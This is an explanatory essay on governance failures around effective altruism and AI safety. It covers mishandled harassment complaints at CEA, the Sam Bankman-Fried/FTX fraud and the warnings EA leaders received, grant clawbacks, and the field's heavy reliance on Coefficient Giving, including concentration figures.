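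Intent still matters when an organisation decides on a penalty or tries to predict future behaviour. In the discussion of the Effective Ventures findings, people defended Cotton-Barratt on these grounds. One woman, who said he had once helped her out of a manipulative situation, thought he was socially clumsy rather than predatory. Another commenter replied that well-meaning people often do great damage through neglect, especially when they underestimate their own power, so good intentions are little guide to the risk of further harm. Cotton-Barratt's record supports that reply, because some of the incidents happened after Wise had told him to change.

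Inexperience is another common explanation, but it seems to be only a partial one. Robinson had written in 2024 that EA organisations often underrate experience. One reader described Riley's document in general terms to four AI chatbots, and all four advised separating the complaint from the sexual material and redacting that material. Experienced personnel staff would probably have done the same. But the chief executive, the chief operating officer and the in-house lawyers also had access to the document, and Lorenz's team director, who was not a personnel specialist, pushed for an outside review as soon as she heard of the complaint. Wise had been doing her job for years when she mishandled the Cotton-Barratt case. Hiring experienced people will help, but organisations also need someone who can overrule them.

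Much of the silence came from people's fear for their careers. TIME's sources asked for anonymity for this reason, and the woman who had spent seven years in EA said it was why she had not reported. At CEA, the recipient who told Lorenz about the document was afraid of getting into trouble, and Lorenz thought many senior colleagues were unwilling to disagree with the leadership. Worry about the accused man's career also did damage. In the San Francisco house, the woman who had complained felt that his important job was a focus of the whole mediation.

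CEA's leaders had less reason to fear for their jobs, but they had a conflict of interest. Robinson and others had read the document and done nothing, so a serious inquiry into it would also have examined their own conduct. Wise was in a similar position with a friend who sat on her employer's board. In both cases the response became much firmer once the matter reached people with less at stake. Conflict of interest fits the evidence better than any of the cultural explanations, although two cases cannot prove it.

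### Whether harassment is more common than elsewhere

The available figures do not show whether harassment is more common in EA than in technology companies or universities. Wise's 20 complaints a year would be about one for every 300 people at the main EA conferences in 2022, but the complaints ranged from awkward remarks to alleged assaults and could concern people who had never attended. If the team heard about only one incident in ten, the rate would be one incident for every 30 attendees. Technology companies and universities usually measure harassment by asking people about their own experience, reported or not, so their survey results are not comparable with complaint counts.

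TIME also cited a 2020 community survey, but only for its finding that more than 70% of EA members were male. With that ratio, women might have a worse time even if the men behave no worse than men elsewhere. If every man made one unwanted advance a year, each woman would receive one on average in a group of 50 men and 50 women, but 2.3 in a group of 70 men and 30 women. Among alignment researchers, 84% of whom were male in AE Studio's survey, she would receive more than five. The same arithmetic applies to any mostly male field, including much of the technology industry.

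What happened to Lorenz also happens in technology companies unconnected to EA. Astrix (2026), in *Reflecting On a Few Very, Very Strange Years*, recalls the case of Susan Fowler, an engineer at Uber. Fowler wrote in 2017 that a man had harassed her and that the company had refused to discipline him because he was a "high performer". Uber was far larger than CEA and had a proper personnel department. Some commentators think people exaggerate the role of the Bay Area's sexual culture. Reason's *AI orgy gossip gets packaged as #MeToo* (2026) ridicules the idea that sex parties are what holds women in Silicon Valley back.

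Even if harassment is no more common in AI safety than elsewhere, it can harm the victim more, because she has worse options if she leaves and people at her next workplace may know the man she complained about. In October 2026, Lorenz, who has stayed in the field, and two colleagues began collecting reports of harassment to press funders for minimum standards (Lorenz 2026, *Discrimination in AI safety*). Because they are asking people with bad experiences to come forward, the reports may show how complaints go wrong but not how often harassment occurs.

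## A celebrity donor: Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, and controlled the trading firm Alameda Research. He was also the most famous donor in EA and, for most of 2022, an important funder of AI safety. He advertised FTX during the Super Bowl, testified before Congress and won endorsements from the quarterback Tom Brady and the comedian Larry David. Former colleagues had been warning EA leaders about his honesty since 2018, but his fame and money seem to have made those warnings easier to set aside.

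### The fraud and the court cases

FTX's customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried assured them that their deposits were safe while he moved billions of dollars of them to Alameda and spent customers' money on property, political donations and investments. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in November 2022, FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy. Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, gives the losses as about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

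A jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts in November 2023, according to AllSides' *Bankman-Fried Appeals Fraud Conviction and 25-Year Sentence* (2024). Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March and said he had repeatedly committed perjury at the trial. The court also ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

Bankman-Fried maintains that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone. Some of its investments did turn out very well, and Molly White, who writes a cryptocurrency industry newsletter, notes that FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic paid for a substantial part of what customers got back. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the judge should have let the jury hear that the investments were sound, but the court rejected this in June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that customers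 "were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money", however strongly he believed he might return it.

In April, Kaplan denied Bankman-Fried's motion for a new trial (Bloomberg, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026). Bankman-Fried has also applied for a presidential pardon (Grinstein, *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon*, 2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review both the conviction and the forfeiture, which he calls a "crushing fine" (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). By early December 2026 no one had reported a decision on either request, and the conviction stands.

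### What Bankman-Fried and EA gave each other

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of CEA, met Bankman-Fried in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do the most good by taking a highly paid job in finance and giving the money away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Around 2017 he was one of CEA's largest donors, and he also worked there and sat on its board.

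In the autumn of 2017 Bankman-Fried founded Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been CEA's chief executive. Almost everyone who joined early was an effective altruist, and the founders planned to donate half the profits. Two EA donors provided the first money. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety, lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023) cites sources who said that without these donors Alameda would have needed months to raise close to that much, and would never have got such good terms.

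EA therefore gave Bankman-Fried cheap capital, a staff who believed in him, and a reason for being rich that the public could admire. One FTX advertisement showed his photograph with the words "I'm on crypto because I want to make the biggest global impact for good". Admiring profiles described a billionaire who drove a Toyota Corolla and slept on a beanbag. But he also flew by private jet and lived in a luxury penthouse in the Bahamas, so visitors could have seen that the frugal image was at best incomplete.

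In return, EA got money and a celebrity supporter. MacAskill called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam" in a 2022 podcast and said Bankman-Fried's new fund could be an enormous turning point for EA. That August, Bankman-Fried hosted a dinner for MacAskill's new book at a Manhattan restaurant where the tasting menu cost $438 a head.

Text messages from 2022 show how a personal endorsement could take the place of checking. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried as a possible investor. "You vouch for him?" Musk asked. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied, adding that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to the long-term future of humanity.

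In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) later answered readers who asked why he had got involved. He wrote that Bankman-Fried thought Twitter would be a profitable investment, which would leave him more to give away. MacAskill said he had no strong view on that and only wanted to let Bankman-Fried and Musk talk. He was in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half of his fortune, which would have come to over $100 billion. This explains the introduction, but MacAskill also vouched for Bankman-Fried, which goes further. He was an old friend whose own causes stood to gain from Bankman-Fried's wealth, and he knew much more about Bankman-Fried's stated ideals than about his accounts.

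### The dispute at Alameda

Alameda was in trouble within months. Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer there, told TIME that the firm did not know how much money it had and had no clear record of its trades. Another former colleague said Bankman-Fried took "dangerous and egregious shortcuts" with basic financial controls and often hid them. Three former employees said he had inappropriate romantic relationships with subordinates. Early executives believed he had agreed to keep only 40% of the firm, but two people told TIME he had registered himself as its sole owner.

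In early April 2018, four executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley and offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive. They had prepared a document accusing him of gross negligence, "misreporting numbers" and failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He listened in silence and left, and the next day he refused to resign. The rest of the management team then resigned, along with about half of the 30 employees. Mac Aulay, an Australian whose visa depended on the job, had to leave the country.

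Former employees' accounts of Bankman-Fried differ. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* is by someone who spent about three months at Alameda in early 2018 and quit in the same exodus. The writer thought Bankman-Fried was a bad manager who never prepared for their meetings and played video games instead of talking. But Bankman-Fried let the writer warn job candidates not to join, and the severance agreement did not forbid criticism. He also paid the writer in cash for shares they had only discussed, when most founders would probably have paid nothing. The writer was more than 80% confident that the quarrel over ownership was more complicated than TIME suggested.

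This account has some credibility because its writer had given up a company to join Alameda, blamed Bankman-Fried for its failure and had little reason to flatter him. The writer agreed with the complaint about record-keeping, saying that Alameda's accounting was bad, and regretted not predicting that FTX's would be too.

### Who heard the warnings

According to TIME's sources, Mac Aulay and others began raising their concerns with three senior people in EA shortly before the confrontation. TIME interviewed seven people, most of them anonymous, and saw emails and other documents from the time.

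| Person and position | What they reportedly heard | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, co-founder of CEA | At least three people cautioned him in 2018 and 2019. Complaints covered lying, relationships with subordinates and a refusal to follow standard business practices | Declined to answer in 2023 because an investigation was under way. Has since said he did not know about the relationships |
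| Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran Bankman-Fried's fund | Repeated warnings on the same subjects | Declined to answer, citing the same investigation |
| Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy | Concerns about Bankman-Fried's honesty and business ethics | Did not respond to TIME's questions |

TIME's sources said the leaders played down the complaints or treated them as a typical start-up quarrel. One person told other senior effective altruists in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Bouscal was with Mac Aulay at an airport in late 2018 when she spoke to MacAskill by phone, and recalls that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side" and "basically threatened" her. Bouscal is a named source, but is also a close friend and former partner of Mac Aulay's and was describing a conversation between two other people. MacAskill did not discuss the call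 with TIME.

Some of the leaders distrusted Mac Aulay after internal disputes at CEA. That would have been a fair reason to look for other witnesses, and many were available because half the firm had just quit. The discussion reached CEA's board, and Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported the debate soon after FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019, and CEA did not reply when TIME asked why.

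His standing also discouraged others from speaking up. One early employee kept quiet partly because Bankman-Fried was close to MacAskill and the employee might want a job in EA. Someone who did speak up alleged that Bankman-Fried had said, "I could destroy you", because MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him.

### What people knew about his character and about fraud

Nobody who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 says they reported a specific crime or foresaw what happened at FTX. They could hardly have done so, because they had left Alameda a year before FTX opened in the spring of 2019. TIME reported that no one had accused senior EA figures of criminal behaviour. Days after the collapse, MacAskill (2022) wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that FTX's leaders had more likely than not used customer deposits to rescue Alameda, and he condemned them for it.

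The leaders reportedly did hear complaints that Bankman-Fried had lied to colleagues, broken a promise about shares and slept with subordinates. Such complaints justify distrust, but they are poor evidence of any particular crime, since most dishonest bosses never commit an $8 billion fraud.

Some of the complaints in the executives' document, however, were about money. Readers of MacAskill's 2024 post disagreed about how much these complaints should have revealed. One argued that lying to investors is close to a definition of fraud, and that Alameda had kept all its money in "one pool", a recognised warning sign. Another replied that a firm trading with its own capital normally has no reason to keep separate pools. That is a good answer for Alameda in early 2018, when it had no exchange customers, but it does not address the complaint about misreporting to investors. It is unclear whether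 the EA leaders saw the document, which would have given them grounds to ask for the accounts, or only heard a general description of the dispute.

In July 2022, shortly before FTX collapsed, a participant in a private online channel for EA leaders gave another warning that Bankman-Fried's reputation was very bad in some circles and might get much worse, but admitted having no data. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2024) cites the *New Yorker* as reporting that many leaders had received a warning that he was under criminal investigation. The post adds that leaders' only public response was to deny having personally seen it. The *New Yorker* article, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, concluded that EA's leaders could not have known FTX would collapse but had every incentive to ignore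 warnings.

### Whether professional investors' mistakes excuse EA

The best defence of the EA leaders is that people with much more financial expertise also missed the fraud. Venture capital firms examined FTX and then invested large sums in it, and the company had audited accounts. The former Alameda employee was baffled that a company could pass such checks while circulating a balance sheet with an $8 billion entry for a "hidden poorly labeled account".

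The checks on FTX were weaker than they seemed, so its reputation rested on many people's confidence and very little independent scrutiny. One reader found that FTX's auditors had not examined its internal controls, a step the law does not require for private companies. Another, after skimming a lawsuit against the investors, thought they were much more likely to have been rushed or sloppy than to have known about the theft. Each investor could also be reassured by the others' involvement.

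This is a good defence against the charge that EA's leaders should have uncovered the theft of deposits, since a philosopher running a charity could not be expected to find what auditors had missed. It is a weaker defence of their decision to praise Bankman-Fried. Investors could ask for FTX's accounts but may never have spoken to the people who left Alameda in 2018, several of whom EA's leaders knew personally. A venture capital firm also expects many of its investments to fail and loses only what it put in, whereas MacAskill and others were risking the reputation of a movement that included thousands of people who had never met Bankman-Fried.

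Some of TIME's sources thought the motive was money. One said that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich. This is a guess about other people's motives, but a plausible one. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a discussion of whether EA is ready for its next wave of wealth, a commenter who had talked to Bankman-Fried admitted fearing to insult him even after the crash, in case he became powerful again.

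### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with Beckstead in charge and MacAskill as an adviser. It made grants for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and protection against pandemics. It hoped to give away at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion.

It moved fast. An open call drew well over a thousand applications, and the staff tried to answer most of them within about two weeks. The fund also gave dozens of outsiders, called regrantors, budgets to hand out largely on their own judgment. A regrantor who knew a promising researcher could recommend a grant without waiting for a committee. By the end of June the fund had made more than 250 grants and investments, and regrantors had chosen most of them, although most of the money went to larger projects picked by the staff. (The pace led to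 complaints about free spending and insincere applicants.)

TIME put the total at more than $160 million in under nine months. About $33 million of it went to organisations connected to MacAskill. CEA got $13.9 million, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, got $17.9 million, and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford got $1.2 million. MacAskill sat on the advisory boards of Longview and the Institute. These links meant that the people best placed to question Bankman-Fried were also spending his money, though they do not show that the grants were bad.

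The share that went to AI safety is uncertain because many grants covered several subjects. The New York Times counted more than $530 million from Bankman-Fried and his colleagues to over 70 AI-related companies, research groups and individuals. About $500 million of that was the investment in Anthropic, which left around $30 million for everyone else. If all $30 million came from the Future Fund, AI would account for a little under a fifth of its grants. Much of the rest went to bioscience firms and others with no clear connection to EA.

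### Unpaid grants and clawbacks

Beckstead and the rest of the Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients had hired staff or left jobs because of those promises. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* says the loss of funding hurt nonprofits that had been counting on the money.

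Recipients who had already been paid risked having to return the money, in what is called a clawback. A bankruptcy estate collects a failed company's assets to repay its creditors. American law often lets the estate recover gifts the company made in the years before it failed, even from recipients who did nothing wrong, because the company got nothing of equal value in return. A charity that had received $2 million and spent $1.5 million of it on salaries might have to ask other donors for $1.5 million to repay the full gift.

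Effective Ventures, the parent of CEA, made the largest settlement by an EA organisation. In December 2023 its British and American charities announced that they would pay the estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Guardian reported in June 2024 that the estate had also sought about $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure and CFAR. That claim was also settled.

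Other AI safety groups gave money back without waiting for a claim. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, said soon after the collapse that it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, also returned money. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million, and in October 2023 the estate went to court to seek records of how the payments came about.

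An organisation could return a grant far more easily if it had not spent it. One commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggested that things would have gone quite differently if EA had followed advice to save more of its money for later. Another replied that donors expect charities to use their gifts and might stop giving if the money sat in a bank. Most donors would probably accept a reserve of a few months' spending, but that would not have covered a claim for a full year's grants.

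### Investigations and the missing public account

CEA seems to have looked into Alameda before FTX failed. A person contacted during that inquiry told TIME that it took place in 2019 and that MacAskill conducted part of it. According to AnonymousEAForumAccount, CEA's leaders have not publicly acknowledged it. If MacAskill took part, he was helping to examine a friend he had received complaints about.

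In December 2022 Effective Ventures hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of documents. A year later Effective Ventures announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charity, including its trustees and project leaders, knew about the fraud. The charity did not publish the report, saying this could expose what people had said in confidence and waive its legal privilege.

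That finding answers the most serious question, but most of the criticism is about what leaders heard about Bankman-Fried's honesty, whom they told and why they kept promoting him. Effective Ventures could have published a summary that covered these questions without naming any witness, as it did in the Cotton-Barratt case.

Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board of Effective Ventures over its handling of FTX, called for an external investigation with published results. Kagan wrote of "extensive and significant mistakes made which have not been addressed", and said some leaders had ignored warning signs and then shown little interest in reform. AnonymousEAForumAccount repeated the call in July 2024 and listed places where MacAskill's account of what he had heard, and when, conflicts with TIME's. *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime* makes the same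 demand, citing integrity and accountability, and points out that most businesses and political parties would investigate themselves after such a scandal.

In 2024, MacAskill explained his silence about FTX. His lawyers initially advised him to say nothing. By March 2023 he had a post ready, but Mintz objected that it might influence other witnesses, and MacAskill recalled the firm saying it might resign if he published. The report was finished by December, and he discussed FTX at length in podcasts released the following April, 17 months after the collapse. He still felt "pretty clueless" about what the right decision would have been, and feared that speaking could lead to unfair lawsuits against him or others.

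Readers of *Personal reflections on FTX* disagreed about the legal advice. One, who had worked at a multinational company for 20 years, thought it was right and that EA should present itself as another victim, because admitting mistakes would only direct some of the public's anger away from Bankman-Fried. Another objected that companies using this approach also quickly remove everyone close to a scandal, guilty or not. This reader argued that EA had declined to do that because it would be unfair, so it could not then refuse a public inquiry because companies do not hold them. A lawsuit could also force people to answer hostile questions under oath, which gave even innocent organisations a reason to stay quiet.

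Some critics think EA's ideas contributed to the crime. One reader claimed that effective altruists, about one in a million people worldwide, had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history. This is weak evidence, because a single fraud is more than 10% of any list with fewer than ten entries. The reader also argued that a mostly EA group ran the scheme and may have justified it by the good the money would do. That argument deserves more attention, and an inquiry limited to who knew about the fraud would not settle it.

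The case for a fuller account seems strong. The need to protect witnesses and avoid lawsuits explains the delay until the end of 2023 better than the delay since then. People who gave up other careers for EA still cannot tell whether its leaders misjudged an ambiguous quarrel or set aside good evidence because the accused was rich.

### What checks on a donor can find

A charity could have learned a good deal about Bankman-Fried through ordinary inquiries. It could have called people who had left Alameda and asked who owned the firm. It could have asked what FTX's auditors had examined, and why the head of an exchange also controlled a trading firm that did business on it. A visit to the Bahamas would have shown that he lived less frugally than his image suggested. These inquiries would have revealed that he had serious critics among former colleagues and that few people could check what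 he did with other people's money, though they would not have proved a crime.

Such checks could not have uncovered the theft itself. A charity has no right to trace deposits through an exchange, and the appeals court found that Bankman-Fried had falsified business records to hide his transactions. A donor who deceives auditors and lenders can deceive a grant recipient too. Refusing every donor with angry former colleagues would not work either, because many founders have them and most of those founders are not criminals.

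The former Alameda employee thought that relying on people to notice warning signs was too fragile, and preferred checks that run by default for every donor. Such checks would suit this case well because a charity could ask questions without first accusing its benefactor, and no junior employee would have to insist on asking them. The checks would work better if they were done by someone whose salary did not depend on the gift. At the Future Fund, by contrast, the man in charge was giving away Bankman-Fried's money and had reportedly heard the warnings himself.

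How much a charity needs to know about a donor also depends on what it plans to do. It may reasonably accept a gift from someone with a mixed reputation if the money appears lawful and the charity could afford to pay it back. It needs more confidence in the donor's honesty to offer him a board seat, and still more to endorse him publicly, because other people will act on the endorsement. Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019, but MacAskill was still vouching for him in 2022. If he left because of doubts about his honesty, those doubts were also a reason to stop vouching for him.

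Checking where a donor's money comes from is useful even though it cannot predict whether the fortune will last. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics and has written about the donations expected from Anthropic's staff, told Transformer that no one would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. A charity that relied on such gifts could still lose future income, but it would not have to repay what it had already spent.

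## Dependence on one dominant funder

In early 2022, AI safety seemed about to have two very large funders. After FTX collapsed that November, the field had one, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Critics of this concentration worry that when one organisation pays for most of a field, its preferences and mistakes affect nearly everyone who works there, however well its staff behave. They do not accuse Coefficient Giving of fraud or similar misconduct.

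### How one buyer shapes a field

Economists call a market with one buyer and many sellers a monopsony. A dairy farmer with a single customer has to supply whatever that customer wants, at the price it offers. An AI safety nonprofit is in much the same position if only one funder could cover its payroll.

Suppose a research group of ten people gets 80% of its budget from one funder. The director thinks one project is better than another but suspects the funder would prefer the other. Choosing the better project puts ten jobs at risk, so the director proposes the one the funder seems to prefer. Nobody at the funder asked for this, and the director may have guessed wrong. If twenty directors make the same guess, the funder never sees twenty proposals it might have liked.

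Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, recalls strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, built software that helps donors divide up their grants. In the online discussion of *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Habryka said that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had discouraged this work, partly by declining to fund it but mostly through chance conversations with its staff and people close to them. Another participant thought it natural for Jaan Tallinn, the donor already using the software, to pay for it. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, told Habryka he was sorry if staff had dissuaded him, because he wanted more funders too.

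A dominant funder's blind spots also affect the whole field. Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research, so a good researcher unknown to its staff may never be considered. It has also cut the number of people who must approve a grant. A typical grant now needs only the person who investigated it and one other, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026. Coefficient approved $10 million towards a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. This speed greatly helps people who would otherwise wait months, but two people can now decide whether an organisation exists.

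In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admits to a blind spot. It was slow to act on the view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and then had to catch up. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a small independent fund, had already been paying for some of that work.

*Regranting in 2026* gives another example of a small funder acting first. In August 2023, four people with grant budgets from Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, an alignment organisation that has since received $160 million from Coefficient, the funder's largest AI safety grant. Manifund was raising money when it told this story and had an incentive to pick a success, so the example does not show that such grants usually succeed.

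A funder's opponents can also become opponents of its grantees. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient's ties to effective altruism helped make it a target for people in the industry who think fears about AI are overstated. A think tank that gets most of its money from Coefficient can expect the same people to question its independence.

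### How much of the money comes from Coefficient

Manifund lists what each main funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and may give in 2026. The percentages below follow from those amounts.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Share | 2026, expected ($m) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
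| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 6% | 138 | 7% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Regulators who review company mergers often summarise such figures with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, they square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares. One firm with the whole market scores 10,000 (100²), and four equal firms score 2,500 (4 × 25²). Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones.

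With each small funder counted separately, the index is about 5,400 for 2025, of which Coefficient's share alone contributes 5,200. It falls to about 3,300 for 2026. The field was therefore slightly more concentrated in 2025 than if it had two equal funders (5,000), and in 2026 it is about as concentrated as if it had three (3,333). Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. That threshold is meant for companies that might raise prices, so it is only a rough guide to concentration among donors.

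The figures for 2026 are partly guesswork. Leaving out the estimate for the OpenAI Foundation would raise Coefficient's share to 62%. In the summer, Manifund estimated about $350 million for Longview by doubling the six-month rise in a running total on Longview's website, but by November it expected $200 million. Using the older figure would put Coefficient's share at 50%.

Even the 2025 figure depends on which grants are counted. Manifund added up the public grants of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million, which would make its share 69%. The public list omits the $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory.

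Some of Moskovitz's money is counted under other funders, which hides part of the concentration. He is paying for about $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, the platform Habryka launched. Adding both amounts to Coefficient's $1 billion raises the 2026 share from 54% to 56%.

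Coefficient's share ranges from about 30% to just over 70%, depending on what people count. In 2025 it made 232 of the 511 grants by funders whose grants Manifund could count. That is 45%, lower than its share of the dollars because its grants tend to be larger. Including money from outside philanthropy lowers its share further. If AI companies and governments spent another $800 million on safety in 2025, Coefficient's $409 million would be 30% of the total. Counting several years together also changes the share. Manifund's grant database, which goes back to 2007, held $2.8 billion from over 700 funders when *Announcing Trace* introduced it, and $3.5 billion by November 2026.

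These percentages don't measure how much a particular person depends on Coefficient. A researcher at a company may not depend on it at all. A small nonprofit that Coefficient turns down has fewer alternatives than the table suggests, because most other funders also choose their own grantees. Only six of the funders Manifund lists take general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, roughly a quarter of which also comes from Moskovitz.

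### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Most of Coefficient's money comes through Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that its rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin" and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on areas they had the time and conviction to support. It also said that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the cuts did not reflect a judgement on the value of the grantees' work.

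Neither organisation published a list of the areas. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient, gave research on whether AI systems could have moral standing as an example of work Good Ventures would not fund. A commenter added the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Habryka later wrote that Good Ventures would not fund rationalist community building either.

Many readers of *An update from Good Ventures* thought Moskovitz was protecting his reputation, but he replied in the discussion that this explanation was too narrow. He said that every new area also took attention and energy, which he had much less of than money. He had disagreed with the results of too many grants to keep trusting Open Philanthropy's judgement by default, and he no longer wanted to discover that he had paid for a platform for "somebody I personally loathe".

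Moskovitz had once suggested giving money to an independent organisation and letting it choose the grants, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. He had already seen this happen in San Francisco, where people blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney. In 2019 his foundation had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported the district attorney, but Moskovitz himself had not voted for the man.

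A donor is entitled to stop paying for things he doesn't believe in, and Moskovitz's reasons seem sincere. But nobody else was ready to take over the funding. Berger wrote at the time that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk". In a field with ten similar donors, a 5% cut would have sent a few grantees looking for a new funder, but here some had no obvious alternative.

Good Ventures partly reversed the decision in October 2025. Berger announced that it would again consider research on the moral standing of AI, and would look case by case at a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas.

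### What happened to Lightcone

In late 2024, Habryka wrote in the fundraising appeal *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that Good Ventures would accept no more recommendations to fund Lightcone. He wrote that Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and needed $3 million for the next year.

Poor results do not seem to have been the reason. Habryka believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff thought LessWrong well worth funding. In 2020 Open Philanthropy had surveyed people it thought were doing good work about what had helped them. It estimated that LessWrong cost about $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the career advisers 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. Habryka had an obvious interest in publishing these numbers, and noted that they were only one of many things Open Philanthropy considered.

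Good Ventures was not the only cause of Lightcone's difficulties. Lightcone's budget fell from $8 million to $3 million a year during 2023, before the announcement. Open Philanthropy had already stopped funding everything at Lightcone except LessWrong, and the FTX collapse had left Lightcone with one fewer funder, a settlement to pay and large legal fees. Tallinn advanced money to help with the settlement, and Lightcone is repaying it out of his future grants. This halved what Lightcone could expect from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

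Lightcone survived with help from individual donors, including Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made fortunes in cryptocurrency and each gave $1 million in 2023. But few organisations that lose their main funder can ask a large readership for help, and even Lightcone still struggles to raise enough. By mid-2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* had raised about $1.46 million of its $2 million goal.

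Habryka called the new policy more of a "blacklist" than a change of priorities, because it ruled out Lightcone's AI safety work as well as its community-building. Moskovitz replied that he could not get to know every grantee and needed a broad rule. He has since put money into Lightcone Commons, so he did not break with Habryka completely.

### Whether dependence keeps people quiet

People who keep quiet to protect their income rarely say so in public, so there is little direct evidence. Habryka spoke under his own name in a 2025 podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He said that a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If he is right, staff were guessing at the donor's wishes much as grantees guess at the staff's. The hosts, who had invited Open Philanthropy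 to respond, warned that the episode was one-sided.

Moskovitz came close to confirming part of this in 2024. He accepted Habryka's impression that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", and said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. He was talking about Open Philanthropy's own employees, many of whom disagreed with him, so the remark is weaker evidence of a chilling effect on grantees.

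An anonymous critic in the same discussion alleged that Open Philanthropy had told its staff to drop the abandoned areas altogether instead of looking for other donors. The critic would not reveal any sources, to avoid being identified. Berger denied the allegation and pointed out that he had publicly invited other funders to get in touch. The critic may have feared losing a grant or a job, but did not say so, and many people use pseudonyms online out of habit.

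Other participants criticised the funder freely. One, writing from a grantee's point of view, had heard "so much frustration & disappointment" about Open Philanthropy over the years, along with a lot of praise, and had often criticised it in person. Habryka went much further and said its grants as a whole were probably bad for the world, but he had already lost the funding that a critic might worry about losing.

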